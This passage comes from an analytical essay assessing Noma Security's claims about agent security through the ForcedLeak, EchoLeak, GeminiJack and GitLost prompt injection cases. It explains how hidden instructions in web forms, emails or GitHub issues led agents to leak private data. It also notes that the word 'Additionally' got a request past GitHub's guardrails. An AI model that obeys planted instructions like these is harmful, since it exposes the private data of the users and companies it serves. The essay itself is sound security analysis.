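ForcedLeak is good evidence that agents act on what they read. AgentSmith did not involve prompt injection, so it is not good evidence for that claim. In Braun's older terms, AgentSmith was mostly an AI-related problem, because a stranger's settings redirected traffic, which could happen in software with no model in it.

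The claim about existing tools holds up less well. ForcedLeak exploited something specific to language models, but it also needed an expired domain on an allowlist, which a routine review of domain registrations could have found. According to Willison, Salesforce's first repair was to audit and correct that list. Çelebi compares the attack to cross-site scripting, in which someone submits code through a web page so that it runs in another person's browser. Websites have long defended against this by removing or disabling HTML, the code that web pages use, in what visitors submit. Noma's planted text contained an HTML image tag, so this defense might have stopped the attack as Noma wrote it. But an attacker could probably have got around it by describing the image in words and letting the agent write the tag.

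Braun has a stronger case when he says that a leak through a model's response does not look like a file transfer. In ForcedLeak, the employee's browser requested what appeared to be a small picture from a domain with "salesforce" in its name. A company's network monitoring could record that request without giving anyone a reason to look at it.

Neither case is much evidence about whether companies know which agents they run. A business using Agentforce would know it had bought the product. But it might have missed that the agent read text from strangers and could also open customer records, and a map of the agent's connections could have shown that. For AgentSmith, an inventory would have helped only if it recorded the server address in each agent's settings, because a list of agent names would have looked normal.

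Some outside reporting supports the general point. Security Boulevard's *Noma Security*, a page collecting the site's coverage, summarises an April 2026 article by Teri Robinson, which draws on research by MIND and reports that most security teams do not know what their agents are doing. It also summarises an article by Jack Poller about a gap that an inventory would not close. Poller writes that connections between agents and outside tools often produce structured logs, but the "skills" that guide an agent's reasoning leave investigators almost nothing to examine.

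AgentSmith supports Braun's call for supply-chain checks more directly than anything else in the two cases. But the remedies are familiar from other software. Outside experts' comments in Security Magazine include a call for thorough vetting of agents and their components, which is also standard advice for code packages. LangChain's warnings and its 2026 block were not specific to AI either. A specialised scanner could still make vetting faster, particularly for a company with thousands of prompts.

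Both vendors also fixed the flaws Noma had found in their services, so customers did not need another company's product to fix them. This is an objection to Braun's conclusion, but it applies only after a fix exists. Until then, a customer has only its own defences and doesn't know which flaw it is defending against. After PipeLeak and SalesBleed, a customer could reasonably want protection that doesn't depend on the vendor finding every flaw first.

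### Would Noma's product have stopped ForcedLeak?

In the October 2025 press release, Noma said customers could use its platform to "both identify and mitigate" chains of flaws such as ForcedLeak. It gave no test results, and it does not appear to have published any since. A useful test would run many wordings of the attack against an Agentforce agent with Noma's product switched on, and count both the attacks that got through and the genuine enquiries blocked by mistake. The mistaken blocks matter because a sales team will turn off a filter that stops real customers.

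Live monitoring may not catch everything. Tron told Çelebi that getting an AI to understand what is malicious in a prompt is "a complicated issue". He was explaining why Salesforce's patches had not removed the underlying problem, but Noma's detectors face the same difficulty. Tron also expected Salesforce to add stronger prompt filtering, which would leave less for an outside product to do.

The inventory part of the claim is easier to believe. Ynetnews lists Agentforce among the platforms the Agentic Risk Map supports, so Noma could plausibly have warned a customer that an agent was reading public form submissions and customer records together. The customer might then have limited the agent's access. The map would have been less likely to reveal the expired domain, which was in a list Salesforce maintained.

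Noma's press release also quotes a Gartner forecast that, through 2029, more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will use prompt injection to exploit access control problems. If the forecast is right, much of the protection will come from giving agents fewer permissions, which security teams already know how to do for people and programs.

Braun sometimes presents dedicated tools as part of a company's wider security. When Noma joined an Amazon service that sells several companies' security products under one contract, he praised "purpose-built security" embedded in customers' existing operations, according to Content Engine LLC's *Noma AI Security Integrates with New Extended Plan for AWS Security Hub*. This position is more modest than calling for a new security system for agents, and the two cases fit it better.

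### What Noma stood to gain

Noma sells the remedy that Braun recommends. It announced the $100 million round between the AgentSmith and ForcedLeak publications, bringing its total funding to $132 million, according to CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities*. In *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*, Globes cited unnamed sources who said investors had valued the company at $400 million. Noma said its annual recurring revenue had grown by 1,300% but did not disclose the amount, so it may have grown from a small base.

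At the time, Braun called Noma the only vendor with an end-to-end platform built for the risks of agents. That was a sales claim, and it would be harder to make now. Zenity, whose researchers later found SalesBleed, raised $125 million in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In December, Mint Security raised $35 million to find, monitor and block risky agent actions, according to *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors evidently expect companies to buy such tools, but the funding isn't evidence that the tools work.

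Other security companies used the same evidence to support their own products. Miller, writing for the data security company Varonis, cited ForcedLeak to argue that "data-centric security is no longer optional", meaning that companies should protect the data as well as monitor the agents.

The vendors confirmed the flaws and changed their products, which is the best reply to suspicion about Noma's motives. Itay Ravia, who led the rival research group Aim Labs, had good reason to point out a weak finding, but he disputed only how new ForcedLeak was.

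### Was ForcedLeak new?

Levi said ForcedLeak showed that agents present a "fundamentally different and expanded attack surface" compared with chatbots that only answer what the user types. Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a Salesforce variant of EchoLeak, which Aim Labs had disclosed earlier in 2025. Willison called it a "classic lethal trifecta" bug.

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material and put that material in the address of an image. Aim Labs called it the first "zero-click" AI flaw that let data out, because the victim did not have to click anything. ForcedLeak worked in largely the same way, but the instructions arrived through a web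 form and the data went to a lapsed domain.

Ravia said such flaws were endemic to agents that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the text the model reads. The comparison is fair, although he too had an interest in it, because his group gets credit for finding the pattern first.

The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for the combination of three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Anyone who controls the untrusted content can plant instructions in it that make such an agent send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the planted instructions.

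| | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | the user's emails and files | an email | an image address |
| ForcedLeak | sales leads | a web form | an image address |
| GeminiJack | emails, calendars and documents | an email, invite or shared document | an outside website or email address |

Levi was comparing agents with chatbots, while Ravia was comparing ForcedLeak with an earlier flaw in a similar product, so they do not really contradict each other. Levi's claim is reasonable for agents in general, but ForcedLeak was a weak example of it. The Salesforce agent looked up some records and wrote a reply, much as Copilot had done in EchoLeak.

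The weakness behind ForcedLeak has appeared in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and Google. This makes ForcedLeak less original but strengthens Braun's argument. A patch from Salesforce would be enough if only Salesforce had the weakness, but since other vendors have it too, a company that uses several agents has good reason to want a defence that covers them all.

AI vendors can build that defence themselves, without a product from a company like Noma. Google (2025) explained in June 2025 that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's image route does not apply to it. This blocks a whole type of leak without having to recognise the malicious prompt. But vendors can leave gaps elsewhere. Six months later, Noma disclosed the GeminiJack vulnerability in Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses. Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique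 Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025) reported that planted instructions could make an agent send files to an outside website or email address. Noma called this "an architectural weakness", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*.

### From what a model says to what it does

Noma's later research provided a better example for Braun's argument. In *GitLost*, published in July 2026, Levi described an attack on Agentic Workflows, a feature of the code-hosting service GitHub that lets an AI agent handle routine tasks in software projects. The workflow Levi attacked started when someone assigned an issue, which is a request or bug report. The agent read the issue and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, which hold each project's code and files, including private ones.

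Levi opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The attack required no password or programming skill. Levi appears to have used his own test repositories, so the demonstration did not expose a real company's code.

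Levi called the cause "a familiar one" and described the attack as textbook indirect prompt injection. He later told CTech that it mattered more that the agent had permissions the attacker lacked. In ForcedLeak, the data left because a browser tried to display the agent's reply, whereas in GitLost the agent itself opened the private repository and published what it found. Noma had shifted its argument from models' outputs to their actions, and GitLost fits that argument much better than ForcedLeak does.

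GitLost also shows a limit of live protection. GitHub had guardrails intended to prevent this kind of leak, but Levi tried variations of the request and found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to carry it out instead of refusing. Noma's detectors may be better than GitHub's guardrails, but an attacker can keep rewording a request to try to get past them too.

By September 2026, Noma was arguing that a model's behaviour, rather than code, now enforces the boundary between trusted and untrusted in an agentic system, and that this "cannot be patched like a bug". GitLost only partly supports this. The model did fail to keep the stranger's instructions apart from its own. But it could read the private files because the workflow's permissions allowed it to, and those permissions are ordinary settings. An agent that answers issues in a public repository rarely needs to read private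 repositories. Without that access, Levi's issue could not have exposed the private file, however he worded it.
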